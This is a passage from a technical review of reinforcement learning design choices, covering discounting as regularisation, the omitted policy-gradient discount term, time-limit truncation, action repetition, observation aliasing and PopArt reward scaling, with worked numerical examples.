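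Another experiment replaced discounting with a fixed horizon, so the network predicted the undiscounted sum of rewards over the next H steps. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually shorter than a full episode. When it learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps and the researchers chose only which prediction to use, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. In this second version, the network's shared layers had to serve every horizon, so choosing a short one did not make them easier to train. Zhang and colleagues conclude that discounting helps partly because a network can more easily find useful internal features for a shorter horizon.

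Tang and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of a long horizon without estimating long-horizon values directly. They start with the value function for a low discount factor γ and add a series of corrections to approach the value function for a higher one, γ′. Each correction treats the previous term as a reward and sums it over the future. For the robot that earns 1 point per step, with γ at 0.99 and γ′ at 0.999, the starting estimate is 100. The first correction raises it to 190 and the second to 271, and the full series converges to 1,000. Stopping early leaves the estimate biased towards the near future, but adding more terms makes it noisier. Using a few terms improved the scores of existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

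### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

An agent with little data can mistake chance events for real patterns. In supervised learning, designers often guard against this with regularisation, such as a penalty on extreme parameter values. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering γ has this kind of effect in temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that learn values by bootstrapping.

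Let γₑ be the discount factor used for evaluation and γ a lower one used for training. Training with γ produces the same sequence of value estimates as training with γₑ after three changes:

- The designer multiplies every reward by γₑ/γ.
- The designer multiplies the learning rate by γ/γₑ.
- The training loss includes a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ).

For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the weight λ is 0.09/1.8 = 0.05, the rewards grow by a factor of 1.1, and the learning rate shrinks by the same factor.

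The proof rearranges the ordinary update. With the lower discount factor, the correction to the estimate is proportional to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Taking out a factor of γ/γₑ turns this into

(γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the rescaled reward and the next state's value discounted by γₑ. The penalty makes the last term slightly larger than the V(s) of an ordinary update, by (γₑ − γ)/γ × V(s).

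As a numerical check, suppose r is 1, V(s) is 5 and V(s′) is 6. Training with γ = 0.9 gives a correction of 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. With γₑ = 0.99 and a reward of 1.1, the error is 1.1 + 5.94 − 5 = 2.04. The penalty subtracts 0.5, leaving 1.54. Dividing by 1.1 to account for the smaller learning rate gives 1.4 again.

The penalty pulls all value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky rewards are less likely to make one state look much better than its neighbours. However, it acts only on states that appear in the data, and more strongly on those that appear often. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly. The equivalence also shows a drawback of lowering γ. The weight λ does not shrink as data accumulate, so the estimates converge to the values for the lower discount factor even when noise is no longer a problem.

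They tested these ideas on 1,000 randomly generated 4 by 4 grids, each with one highly rewarded goal square. The task was to estimate the values of a policy that moved at random, with γₑ at 0.99. When the data set was small, a lower γ gave significantly more accurate estimates. The improvement was larger when the data covered the states evenly, as predicted, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid, so that a short record of its movements represented the whole grid poorly. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters worked about as well as lowering γ.

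Amit and colleagues then trained agents to control simulated robots with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They gave each agent at most 200,000 steps of experience and evaluated it on undiscounted returns. The best discount factors were around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer steps. But results varied widely between robots, and sometimes the ordinary parameter penalty helped more than a lower discount factor. They advise searching for the best γ separately for each environment and amount of data. Alternatively, the agent can adjust γ during training.

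### The discount term that common code leaves out

Algorithms such as A2C and PPO rest on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the discounted return fastest:

gradient = average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ × ψₜ × Qₜ

Here ψₜ is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely, and Qₜ is the discounted return expected from that action onwards. The discounting inside Qₜ reduces the weight of rewards that arrive long after the action. The outer factor γᵗ also reduces the weight of actions taken late in the episode, because their consequences are far from the start.

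Most code keeps the first kind of discounting and drops the second. With γ at 0.99, the outer factor would give a decision at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first decision, so an agent would learn very little from the later parts of a long episode. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, and found that they all omit the factor. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out. Two made false statements about the gradient, including the paper that introduced A3C, the algorithm from which A2C derives.

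Nota and Thomas proved that, in general, the simplified update does not follow the gradient of any objective, including the undiscounted return.

Their proof uses the symmetry of second derivatives. If an update is the gradient of a smooth objective, each component is the slope of that objective with respect to one parameter. The rate at which the first component changes with the second parameter must then equal the rate at which the second component changes with the first parameter.

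The counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, the agent can continue to a second state or stop. In the second state, it can earn 1 point or nothing, and then the episode ends. Let p₁ be the probability of continuing and p₂ the probability of earning the point, each controlled by its own parameter. Writing p₁′ and p₂′ for the slopes of these probabilities, the two components are:

| Component | Correct discounted gradient | Update without the outer factor |
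|---|---|---|
| First parameter | γ × p₁′ × p₂ | γ × p₁′ × p₂ |
| Second parameter | γ × p₁ × p₂′ | p₁ × p₂′ |

In the correct version, both rates of change are γ × p₁′ × p₂′. Removing the outer factor leaves the first unchanged but makes the second p₁′ × p₂′. The two then differ whenever γ is below 1, so this update cannot be the gradient of any objective.

That alone does not necessarily harm the agent. In this example, both components are positive whenever γ is above 0, so the update still makes the agent more likely to continue and to earn the point. Nota and Thomas therefore built a second example in which the simplified update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent in that example has a single parameter, so it must use the same probabilities for its two actions in every state.

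| Action taken throughout | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| a₂ | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

The second choice also determines the third reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0, so each choice gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first choice favours a₁ by 2 points and the second favours a₂ by 4. The correct gradient gives the second choice a weight of γ¹ = 0, so the agent learns a₁. Without the outer factor, both choices have the same weight, so the 4 points outweigh the 2 and the agent learns a₂. This gives the lowest possible return, whether one counts only the first reward or all three. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ at 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough.

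The harm depends on states sharing parameters. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that the simplified update still reaches the best discounted return when the policy has separate parameters for every state. The proof's conditions include exact updates and some chance of starting in each state. With separate parameters, the wrong weights change how quickly the agent learns in each state, which can make learning faster or slower overall. Policies in deep reinforcement learning do share parameters across states. For these policies, the paper showed that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

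### How leaving out the term can help

Zhang and colleagues restored the missing factor in PPO and compared the two versions on 12 tasks, each a combination of a simulated robot and a discount factor. They judged both versions by discounted return, which should have favoured the corrected one, but the usual version performed better in 8 of the 12.

Their explanation is that late steps help train the network's shared layers even if they barely affect the discounted return. To test this, they built a third version with two outputs sharing those layers. One output controlled the robot and was trained with the correct weights. The other was trained with the weight that the correct formula removes, 1 − γᵗ, and could influence behaviour only through the shared layers. This version improved on the corrected PPO in all eight tasks and roughly matched the usual PPO in five.

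They then reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens after 59 steps when γ is 0.95. The reversed rewards hardly affected the discounted return, but the usual PPO now did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks, because it was also learning to do well under the reversed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues describe the omission as an inductive bias that "all transitions are equally important". It helps when good behaviour late in an episode resembles good behaviour early on, as it does for a robot that has to keep running. However, these comparisons used only two kinds of robot, and Nota and Thomas still consider the practical success of the simplified update an open question.

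### Whether discounting defines an objective at all

The arguments so far assume that the agent has a definite discounted return to maximise. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) disputes this assumption for continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, which have no natural end.

In such a task, a policy is optimal under the usual definition if it has the highest discounted value in every state. If the agent can store a separate choice for each state, at least one such policy always exists. A neural network with fewer parameters than the world has states usually cannot represent an optimal policy, so the agent can do no better than the best policy the network can represent.

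Suppose a warehouse robot cannot tell two aisles apart, so it must always turn the same way in both. Turning left has a value of 10 in the first aisle and 2 in the second, while turning right has values of 5 and 6. Neither policy is better in both aisles. If the aisles have equal weight, left is better, with an average of 6 against 5.5. If the second has three times the weight of the first, right is better, with an average of 5.75 against 4. The definition does not specify these weights, so it does not determine a best policy.

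One could weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject this because an agent that runs indefinitely may never return to its starting state. They prefer to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But then γ no longer affects the ranking of policies. If the agent's state follows its long-run frequencies, the expected reward at every future step is the same number, the average reward per step r̄, and the discounted return is

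r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

A policy with an average reward of 0.4 has a weighted value of 40 when γ is 0.99 and 4 when γ is 0.9. Either way, the policy with the highest average reward ranks first.

Ordinary discounted algorithms such as Q-learning do not necessarily maximise the average reward. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without considering the choice's effect on how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that repeatedly chooses between 1 point immediately and 2 points after five steps. Q-learning chooses the immediate point when the discount factor γ is low and the later 2 points when it is high. Changing γ therefore changes the problem that these algorithms solve.

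Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward directly. This objective gives every policy a single number, so a best representable policy exists, and the designer doesn't have to choose a horizon. Algorithms for this date back to at least 1993. In theory, a γ close enough to 1 would also give a policy with the highest average reward, but the designer rarely knows how close is enough, and learning becomes less stable as γ rises.

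Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average-reward objective ignores any reward collected over a finite time, and that a small change in the policy can cause a large jump in the average. In the corridor, every policy has a long-run average of 0, because rewards stop once the agent takes a prize. The objective becomes useful if the agent returns to square 3 immediately after each prize. Fetching the coin then earns 1 point every three moves, or 0.33 per move, and fetching the chest earns 10 points every six, or 1.67 per move. With clipped rewards, fetching the chest would earn only 0.17 per move, less than fetching the coin, so removing the discount does not correct a distorted reward.

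The case against discounting is weaker for tasks with real episodes. A game starts from a known position and ends with a score, so each policy has a single expected return from the start, with or without a discount. Naik and colleagues reply that many modern tasks have such long episodes that they are "episodic in name only". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes discounted methods as widespread in continuing tasks but poorly suited to them.

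### Speeding up learning by resetting instead

If designers lower γ only to make learning easier, a method that makes learning easier without changing the best policy would be preferable. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) studies one candidate, which sends the agent back to its starting position with a small fixed probability at each training step. The agent keeps everything it has learned, and the algorithm makes no value update for the jump.

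Treating a reset as the end of an episode would add a hidden reward or penalty, which could change the optimal policy. The algorithm doesn't do this, so resets change only which states the agent trains in. The optimal policy therefore stays the same for an agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each state and action.

On a 120 by 120 grid with a goal 40 moves from the start, moderate reset rates made learning faster. Part of the gain came because resets cut short fruitless wandering, so the agent reached the goal more often. But learning sped up by more than the search for the goal did. Successful attempts also tended to follow shorter paths, so information about the reward spread back to the start in fewer episodes.

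Zhou and colleagues compared resetting with discounting in a second grid, where the start and goal lie on the edge of a cliff. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling loses 100, and an occasional gust of wind pushes the agent towards the edge. Resetting again sped up learning without changing the final policy. Lowering γ made a longer, safer path the best route. The goal is at least 22 moves away, so at the start its 10 points are worth about 8.1 with γ at 0.99 but about five millionths of a point with γ at 0.5. A fall could happen within a few moves, so discounting shrinks its penalty much less.

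Changing γ between 0.3 and 0.99 had almost no effect on how quickly the agent learned the best route for that γ. This suggests that lowering the discount factor is not a general way to speed up learning. The result is compatible with that of Amit and colleagues, who measured something different: how accurately an agent could estimate values from a limited data set.

Resetting has limits too. Zhou and colleagues also trained a DQN agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed. Resetting helped when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the top. It gave no benefit in the standard, shallower valley, or when the agent lost a point at every step and so received useful feedback before it reached the goal. Very frequent resets made learning worse because they interrupted the car before it gained enough speed.

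## What theory says about time limits, repeated actions and processed observations

Random resets don't change the best policy because the learning algorithm does not treat a reset as the end of an episode. Most training code also stops each episode at a fixed time limit, and in that case the policy an agent learns depends on how the algorithm handles the last step.

### Two meanings of a time limit

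A time limit can be part of the task, as when a player has 60 seconds to score and nothing after that counts. It can also be just a convenience for training, as when a designer wants a robot to walk indefinitely but restarts it every few hundred steps so that it practises in varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives a separate update rule for each case.

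When the limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on the time left, so the agent must observe it. The value function takes the number of remaining steps, n, as an extra input, and each update moves the estimate towards

- r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit
- r + γV(s′, n − 1), after any other step

When the limit is only a convenience, more reward would have followed the last step, and the agent should bootstrap from the state it had reached. The estimate then moves towards

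- r, if the task itself ends
- r + γV(s′), after any other step, including the last one before the time limit

Pardo and colleagues use the term partial-episode bootstrapping for including the estimated value of the next state in the target when a time limit ends an episode. A common mistake is to leave this value out without telling the agent how much time remains. The same state then has a target of r when the limit ends the episode there and r + γV(s′) otherwise, so its estimate settles between the two. Where it settles depends on how often the agent's behaviour puts it in that state at the limit. For the starting state, this happens on one in T visits if the agent stays there for a whole episode of T steps, and never if it always walks away.

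The Last Moment problem shows how observing the clock can help an agent. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It cannot leave B, and every step there costs 1 point. If the episode lasts three steps, jumping on the first step earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping on the second earns 0, and jumping on the third earns 1. An agent that observes the clock can learn to wait and jump on the third step. Without the clock, the agent cannot tell the steps apart, and jumping with any fixed probability above zero has a negative expected return, so its best option is to stay in A.

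In a second example, a grid has one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 point, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learning agents on it, with γ at 0.99. For the agent with a hidden clock, about a third of updates fall on the last step and do not bootstrap. Away from the goals, the value of a square therefore settles at

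−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring square)

The table compares this formula's results with the correct values for each meaning of the limit, on squares where the larger goal is the better target.

| Moves to the larger goal | Real limit, three steps left | Hidden clock, no bootstrapping at the limit | No real limit, bootstrapping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
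| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

An agent that is four moves from the goal with three steps left should stand still. The agent that cannot see the clock sets off anyway, because it has learned to assign value to squares from which it cannot reach the goal in time. Its policy is also wrong for a task without a limit, since it always heads for the nearest goal. When it is next to the smaller goal, it takes the 20 points for a net gain of 19, even if the larger goal is seven moves away and would net about 40. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the 50 points from everywhere.

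Methods that use the full return instead of bootstrapping avoid the leak. But without a clock they still cannot solve the Last Moment problem.

A visible clock also lets an agent take risks only when it is short of time. In another of the study's tasks, a car must advance nine slots to an exit. Waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. One slot from the exit with one step left, the car should overtake. With plenty of time it should wait, because it can reach the exit without risking a collision. A PPO agent with a clock learned to adapt to the time left, while agents without one settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

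### The diving hopper and the hopper that kept going

Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the inputs of PPO agents on 19 continuous control tasks, most of them simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps. This significantly improved scores and made training more stable. With γ at 0.99, agents without this input often scored as well at first but then levelled off, because they reached the time limit more often as they improved. Their training often collapsed when γ was 1.

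If a robot earns 1 point per step in a 1,000-step episode and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value of its state is about 99 with 500 steps left and 63 with 100 left, so the time remaining matters mainly near the end. With γ at 1, the value falls steadily from 1,000 to 0. If the robot can't observe the time remaining, no single estimate can then be right for states that look alike, which is one more reason why training without a discount can fail.

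One of the robots was Hopper, the simulated leg. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the study calls a "photo finish". The dive gained distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce the agent's reward. Agents without a clock did not learn to dive, and with γ at 1 they stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

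The dive is the right behaviour if the agent is judged on its score after 300 steps, but useless for a robot that should keep moving. To train agents to keep moving, Pardo and colleagues removed the clock and bootstrapped at the time limit. A hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps, about two hours. In a separate comparison, agents trained with this change on 300-step episodes clearly outperformed standard PPO on long tests, even when standard PPO had trained on 1,000-step episodes. The change also helped in a task with no natural end, pushing a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in 1,000-step tests the agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

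Mishandling time limits can also make stored experience unreliable. DQN and many other algorithms keep a memory of past steps and train on them repeatedly, but how often a state coincides with a timeout changes with the agent's behaviour. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, a larger memory made ordinary Q-learning much worse. Once the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, memory size made almost no difference.

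Handling time limits correctly matters less when the limit is long compared with the effective horizon. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 training runs on five simulated robots, found no apparent benefit from treating 1,000-step limits specially. With γ at 0.99, cutting off the return noticeably distorts the targets only in the last few hundred steps of a 1,000-step episode, but it distorts most of the targets in a 200-step episode.

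### Termination and truncation in software

An algorithm can apply the right rule only if the environment reports why an episode stopped. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between agents and environments, did not clearly separate these reasons. Its successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, such as success or failure, so the value of what follows is zero. Truncation means that time ran out, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the last state's value.

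They give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent can cross it at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the finish is treated as a truncation, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the laps that count.

By default, Gymnasium enforces time limits with a wrapper that reports truncation. If the task has a real deadline, the designer therefore has to report it as a termination and add the clock to the observations. Otherwise a standard algorithm will bootstrap past the deadline. In reward shaping, a potential of zero at the time limit is correct if the return stops there, but an agent that bootstraps should keep the ordinary potential in the last state, because its value estimate already covers what would have followed.

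The choice between termination and truncation also matters for interruptions other than timeouts. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, it acted as a hidden penalty, just as losing a life does in DQN's training. The policy learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, even with the fine-tuning reward fixed at zero, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers then switched to truncation, so that the next state still counted in the value update.

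Even when the signal is correct, a coding error can make the algorithm bootstrap from the wrong state, because many environments restart automatically and return the first observation of the new episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of legged robots, stresses that the algorithm must bootstrap from the state just before the restart. Algorithms that reuse old experience should store that state rather than its estimated value, because the estimate goes out of date as training continues.

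The length of the time limit also affects what an agent discovers. For tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps under different limits. Limits that produced more successes before training also led to better final performance, so the study recommends tuning the limit like any other setting.

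### Repeating actions restricts the policies available

Action repetition makes each decision last for k time steps. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) describes it in two equivalent ways. The first keeps the original environment but allows only policies that hold each action for k steps. The second allows any policy in a new environment, where one step covers k original steps, the reward is the discounted sum of the k original rewards, and the discount factor is γᵏ.

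Requiring an agent to repeat its actions can only lower the best achievable return or leave it unchanged, because an agent that chooses at every step could always imitate one that repeats. Suppose a paddle moves one unit per frame, covers one unit on either side of its centre, and must meet a ball six units away. If each action lasts four frames, the paddle can stop at four or eight units but not in between, so it misses the ball.

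Repetition can still help an agent learn. At 60 frames per second, an agent makes 600 decisions in ten seconds of play without repetition, but only 150 if it repeats each action for four frames, so it has fewer decisions to connect with a late reward. Each decision also has a larger effect. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per second while it steers correctly and nothing otherwise, and the value of its state is about 6.7 points. It loses 0.017 points by steering wrongly for one frame and 0.067 by doing so for four. If a network's value estimates have errors of 0.03 points, it could rank the wrong action above the right one when actions last one frame, but not when they last four.

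*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves that the gap between action values shrinks to zero with the time step. An action held for a time δt changes both the reward and the next state by an amount proportional to δt, so the value of every action approaches the value of the state itself. In continuous time, the two are equal, and the estimates that DQN relies on contain no information about which action is best. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy that Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s, which is to divide the difference between the action's value and the state's value by δt and learn the result, which does not vanish as δt shrinks.

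Very short time steps also weaken exploration. DQN explores by occasionally choosing a random action, but if each action lasts only an instant, the effects of the random ones average out and the agent barely leaves its usual path.

Tallec and colleagues built an algorithm from Baird's idea and compared it with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions. Shorter time steps made DDPG's scores worse or more variable on several simulated robots, while the new algorithm was much less sensitive to step length on most of them. The researchers had adjusted DDPG's discount factor to the step length, so a shrinking horizon cannot explain its sensitivity.

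### When repetition is worth the loss of control

Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, weigh the loss of control against the benefit for learning. They define a task's price of inertia, Δ, as the most an agent can lose, in any state and with any action, by taking that action twice instead of once before acting optimally. The price is low for a car on a straight road and high at the edge of a pit. With k repeats, the best achievable value falls by at most

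Δ × (1 − γᵏ⁻¹) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ)]

Estimation errors cause a separate loss. If every estimated action value is within ε of the correct one, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). This bound falls as k rises, because the agent makes fewer decisions that an error can affect. With γ at 0.99 per time step, the bounds are as follows.

| Source of loss | No repetition | Four repeats |
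|---|---|---|
| Less control | 0 | 75Δ |
| Estimation errors | 198ε | 49ε |

If the estimates are equally accurate in both cases, four repeats give the better guarantee when Δ is less than about 2ε. Repetition should therefore help most when a single extra repeat does little harm and the agent's estimates are poor. However, the bounds are for the worst case and may far exceed actual losses, so a designer cannot use them to choose the number of repeats for a particular game.

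Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested the trade-off on a grid with pits, where they could set Δ by changing the penalty for falling in. The best achievable return dropped with every added repeat. But when they forced random pairs of neighbouring squares to share value estimates, to crudely imitate a neural network's errors, Q-learning scored highest with some repetition.

Their most demanding test was defence in simulated two-against-two football. A defender made about 100 decisions per episode, and its only reward was 1 point at the end if the other side had not scored. Without repetition, it improved only modestly on random play. With 32 repeats, it outperformed a hand-built defender from Helios, a team that had won the RoboCup robot football competition twice. Part of the benefit came from exploration, since random play prevented a goal in 10% of episodes without repetition and in 15%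 when each action lasted 128 steps.

When Metelli and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, the average return rose from 170 without action repetition to 240 with four repeats, then fell to 10 with eight. The effect varies just as much between Atari games. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) report in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* that a skip of 180 frames gave the best result in Seaquest but a score of zero in Breakout.

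### How repetition changes the discount

Standard Atari agents apply the discount once per decision. If each decision lasts k frames, the discount per frame is γ to the power 1/k, and the effective horizon is

1 / (1 − γ^(1/k)) frames

With γ at 0.99 and each action repeated for four frames, the discount per frame is about 0.9975, which gives DQN a horizon of about 400 frames. Without the repeats, the horizon is 100 frames, and a reward 400 frames away counts for about 2% of its full value instead of 37%. To remove the repeats and keep the same horizon, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9975.

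The theoretical analyses hold the discount per time step fixed. With a discount of 0.99 per frame, repeating each action for four frames gives a discount of about 0.96 per decision and a horizon of about 25 decisions, which still covers 100 frames. Repetition then reduces the number of decisions within the horizon without changing how much a delayed reward is worth. In ordinary code with a fixed γ per decision, the same repetition keeps the horizon at 100 decisions but extends it to 400 frames, so it changes the objective as well as the interface.

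If repeating actions helps mainly by shortening the horizon, counted in decisions, then lowering the discount factor γ might help in the same way. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues compared the two on Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-link arm above a given height as quickly as possible. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 cut the average time from about 107 steps to 96. Five repeats with γ at 1 did better than that, and three repeats with γ at 0.999 did best.

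*Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that learn to predict which states they will visit. In a continuous maze, a lower γ with more repeats outperformed a higher γ with fewer repeats when both had a similar horizon in frames. Five to ten repeats worked best, and more than ten removed movements that mattered for the task.

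### When different situations look alike

Processing an observation restricts the agent in much the same way as repeating its actions does. An agent that receives the original images could process them itself and then follow any policy that works on processed images. Processing therefore cannot raise the best achievable return, but it lowers that return if it causes aliasing, meaning that two situations that need different actions look identical.

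Suppose a ball moves left in 70% of cases and right in 30%, and an agent earns 1 point for moving its paddle the same way. An agent that sees the motion can earn 1 point every time. An agent that sees only one still image can do no better than always moving left, which earns 0.7 points on average.

Sometimes the best response to aliasing is to act at random. If a goal lies between two squares that look the same, with walls on the outer sides, an agent that always goes right reaches the goal from the left square but pushes against the wall forever from the right one. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability at each step reaches the goal from either square in two moves on average. PPO can learn such a policy, but DQN cannot represent it directly because it picks the action with the highest estimated value.

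Each step of the DQN recipe can cause aliasing:

- **Greying** merges colours of equal brightness. The usual formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114, so pure red and a medium green both become a grey of about 76 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- **Shrinking** the screen leaves about a fifth of its pixels. In the game Venture, this can smooth away the small dot that represents the player. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by first taking the brightest pixel in each 2 by 2 block.
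- **Cropping** removes whatever lies outside the chosen region. According to *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), standard preprocessing removes the displayed score in most games. The agent still receives points as rewards, so this does no harm unless the best action depends on the total so far.
- **Pooling** two successive frames keeps the brighter value of each pixel. This preserves a bright object that flickers, but erases a dark one on a bright background if it appears in only one of the frames.

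Frame skip hides information too. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent that sees only every fourth frame. Mnih and colleagues therefore used a skip of three for that game, the only setting they changed between games.

Aliasing can also corrupt the values of situations that the agent can tell apart. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with two labelled doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger, in rooms that look the same because both are dark. Suppose the treasure room gives a reward of 1 per step, the tiger room gives none, and the agent enters each equally often. With γ at 0.99, the position outside the treasure door should have a value of 99 and the one outside the tiger door a value of 0. An agent that bootstraps from its latest observation learns a value of 50 for "dark",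 and so estimates 49.5 outside both doors. The labels are enough to choose the right door, so the best achievable policy is unaffected, but the agent's estimates no longer show which door is better. Learning from full returns would avoid this error.

Stacking recent frames removes some aliasing, but the agent still loses information about anything that happened before the oldest frame in the stack and left no trace on the screen. The complete history of observations and actions would remove the ambiguity. Castro notes that the original DQN work defines states as these histories in theory but does not use them in practice, and argues that researchers should treat Atari games as partially observable. Designers can extend the agent's memory by hand if they know which past events matter. For the second phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*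 adds a fifth image to the usual four, showing the screen when the agent last received a reward.

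## Experiments that replace reward clipping with adaptive scaling

Clipping hides differences between rewards, as a grey image hides differences between colours. Castro therefore regards the rewards, like the game states, as partially observable. Several groups have tried to give agents the true rewards while keeping the stable learning that clipping provides.

### What clipping does for learning

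*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Updates grow with the returns, so a learning rate that suits one of these games would be useless in the other. With clipping, the size of the returns depends only on how often rewards arrive.

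Clipping also limits the effect of rare extreme rewards. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes balancing tasks in which a few high-speed moments dominated the squared errors used to train the value function. Capping the rewards reduced the influence of those moments and restored much of the performance where raw rewards had failed. The detailed measurements come from a single random seed.

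The choice of optimiser also matters. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, seems to remove many differences in scale. A similar agent trained by plain gradient descent played little better than at random, whatever the learning rate.

### How PopArt rescales the learning targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing clipping with PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), which adapts the scale of the network's learning targets to each game. In DQN, the target Y for an action is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. PopArt takes three steps for each new target.

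1. It updates a running average of the targets, μ, and of their squares, ν. The step size β sets how quickly these averages change, and the spread of the targets is σ = √(ν − μ²).

 μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

 ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

2. It adjusts the last layer to the new units. That layer multiplies its input h by a weight w and adds a bias b, so the network's prediction in points is σ(wh + b) + μ. The adjustment leaves every prediction unchanged:

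 w ← (σ_old/σ_new) × w

 b ← (σ_old × b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new

3. It trains the network towards the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose the targets so far have a mean of 100 and a spread of 50, so ν is 100² + 50² = 12,500. If β is 0.2 and the next target is 200, the new mean is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, and the new ν is 0.8 × 12,500 + 0.2 × 200² = 18,000. The new spread is √(18,000 − 120²) = 60.

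For a state where h is 2, with w at 0.6 and b at −0.2, the network outputs 1, which stands for 50 × 1 + 100 = 150 points. If only the units changed, this output would stand for 180 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about the state. The second step changes w to 0.5 and b to −0.5, so the output becomes 0.5, which still stands for 60 × 0.5 + 120 = 150 points. The network trains towards the normalised target, 80/60 or about 1.33, only after this step.

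PopArt updates its scale and shift before it trains the network, so however large a target is, its normalised value can't exceed √((1 − β)/β). This limit is 2 in this example and about 100 with the β of 0.0001 that van Hasselt and colleagues used for Atari. They also proved that, for plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to training on the raw targets and dividing the updates to all layers except the last by σ², so doubling the rewards no longer quadruples those updates.

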